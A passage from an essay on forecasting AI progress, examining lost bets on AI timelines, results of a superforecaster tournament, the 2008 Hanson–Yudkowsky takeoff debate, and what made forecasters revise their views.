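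One reader argued that Barnett should have gone further and accepted the original essay's timeline of three to seven years, since the bet tested that hypothesis and he had lost. But losing the bet doesn't justify that conclusion. If the chance of meeting two milestones was 95% on very short timelines and 75% on somewhat longer ones, meeting them would favour the very short timelines by less than 1.3 to 1. Barnett replied that people mean different things by AGI. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

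Barnett deliberately chose benchmarks that he thought people on both sides of the takeoff debate would expect AI to do well on before AGI arrived, including those who expected almost no economic effect until then. That made the bet acceptable to more people, but it also meant he learned little from losing about whether takeoff would be gradual or sudden.

### Accuracy in a larger tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall.

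Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the progress that actually occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Each result alone favours the experts by only between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives 65 to 1, but the results are far from independent, since all four depend on how quickly language models improved.

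*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports that people who did well on the near-term questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than people who did badly. Nobody can therefore use the scores to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

This is weaker evidence of no connection than it sounds. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, the study would have failed to detect a true correlation of 0.15 about half the time. Scores based on 38 questions are also noisy. Most of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and people who are good at predicting things like the cost of renewable energy may not be much better at judging questions about superintelligence.

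Participants mostly forecast near-term events and catastrophes separately. A superforecaster who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold had therefore not committed to what a win would mean for the risk from AI. They could accept a bad score on that question and keep their long-run forecast without being inconsistent.

### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on a blog they shared. They wrote hundreds of pages but gave almost no probabilities or dates. Some of their claims were still clear enough about direction to be checked.

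- Hanson thought that computer emulations of human brains would probably arrive before AI that people had designed. AI has become broadly capable while emulation of a human brain remains far off, so this counts for Yudkowsky.
- Hanson admired Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as millions of logical statements, and Yudkowsky dismissed it. Language models learned far more from ordinary text, which also favours Yudkowsky.
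- Yudkowsky imagined that a small team with the right insight could build powerful AI on modest hardware. The leading systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, which fits Hanson's view better.
- Hanson expected no single project to get far ahead of the rest. Several companies have stayed close together so far, but Yudkowsky's prediction concerned what happens once AI can improve itself.

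Someone who counted these could call it a draw, or make either man the winner by choosing slightly different claims. The list above has the same weakness, because anyone compiling it today already knows how the last eighteen years went. The claims also differ in importance. Hanson could have been wrong about Cyc and still right about takeoff, since his argument about many competing projects doesn't depend on how AI acquires common sense.

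Yudkowsky and Hanson have shown how easily people can fit the same result to opposing views. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games and quickly surpassed earlier programs. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a simple general method had beaten years of accumulated expertise. Hanson answered that it was a specialized system for one game. Neither had said in 2008 how likely such a program was on his view, so when they argued over what it meant, they could only repeat their original disagreement.

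Hanson was also among the few people Barnett named in December 2022 as not having moved towards shorter timelines. He may have been ignoring evidence, or he may have expected that evidence all along. If he had stated a few conditional probabilities in 2008, readers could tell which.

### What went with changing one's mind

Tetlock's study compared experts by how they think. The other cases suggest that some features of the commitments themselves might affect how people respond when their predictions fail. In the table, "graded" means the forecast distinguished degrees of success.

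| Case | Drafted jointly | Outside judge | Graded | Stakes | Response to the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogitate | Yes | Yes | No | Reputation | Both sides kept their theories |
| Barnett and Besiroglu | No | No | No | $500 a bet | Barnett moved his median by over 20 years |
| Olympiad bet | Partly | Partly | No | Reputation | Christiano conceded, but published no new takeoff forecast |
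| AI Futures Project | No | Yes | Yes | Reputation | Moved its forecasts within a week |
| Hanson and Yudkowsky | No | No | No | Reputation | Neither conceded |

Barnett and the AI Futures Project changed their forecasts most, and neither had drafted the test with a rival. This is only weak evidence against joint drafting, because if joint drafting made no difference, there would be a 30% chance that both updaters were among the three cases without it. The five cases are also a biased sample, because people who publish a frank account of their own mistakes were probably already more willing to change their minds.

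However, the pattern has a plausible explanation. People who write their own forecasts tend to choose quantities that matter to their view, such as the speed-up from AI or the date of transformative AI. Rivals who need a shared question may settle for whatever they can both judge, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with the olympiad. The collaboration on AI risk searched much more systematically for shared questions, but it provides no evidence here because its best questions were still years from an answer when it ended.

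An outside judge seems to stop arguments about what the data showed, but not about what failed predictions mean for a theory. After Cogitate, the two sides argued mostly about what the failures meant. Even small stakes may similarly help to get a concession without changing the belief behind the bet. Barnett, Besiroglu, Koch and Christiano all honoured their bets, but only Barnett is known to have greatly changed his belief, and he gave other reasons for the change.

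Grading is the hardest to assess because only the AI Futures Project had it. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine more detailed scenarios, their probabilities for the alternatives added up to well over 100%, and the foxes inflated theirs more than the hedgehogs did. So a forecaster who divides a milestone into several possible results should check that the probabilities still sum to 100% under each view.

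An experiment could separate these features. Researchers could recruit people who disagree about takeoff, have all of them forecast milestones due within a few months, and randomly assign half to publish beforehand how they would update on each outcome. They could then measure how far each person's view moved as a share of the change that person's own probabilities required. If these shares had a standard deviation of 60 percentage points, a study with about 35 people in each group who had missed a forecast would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs.
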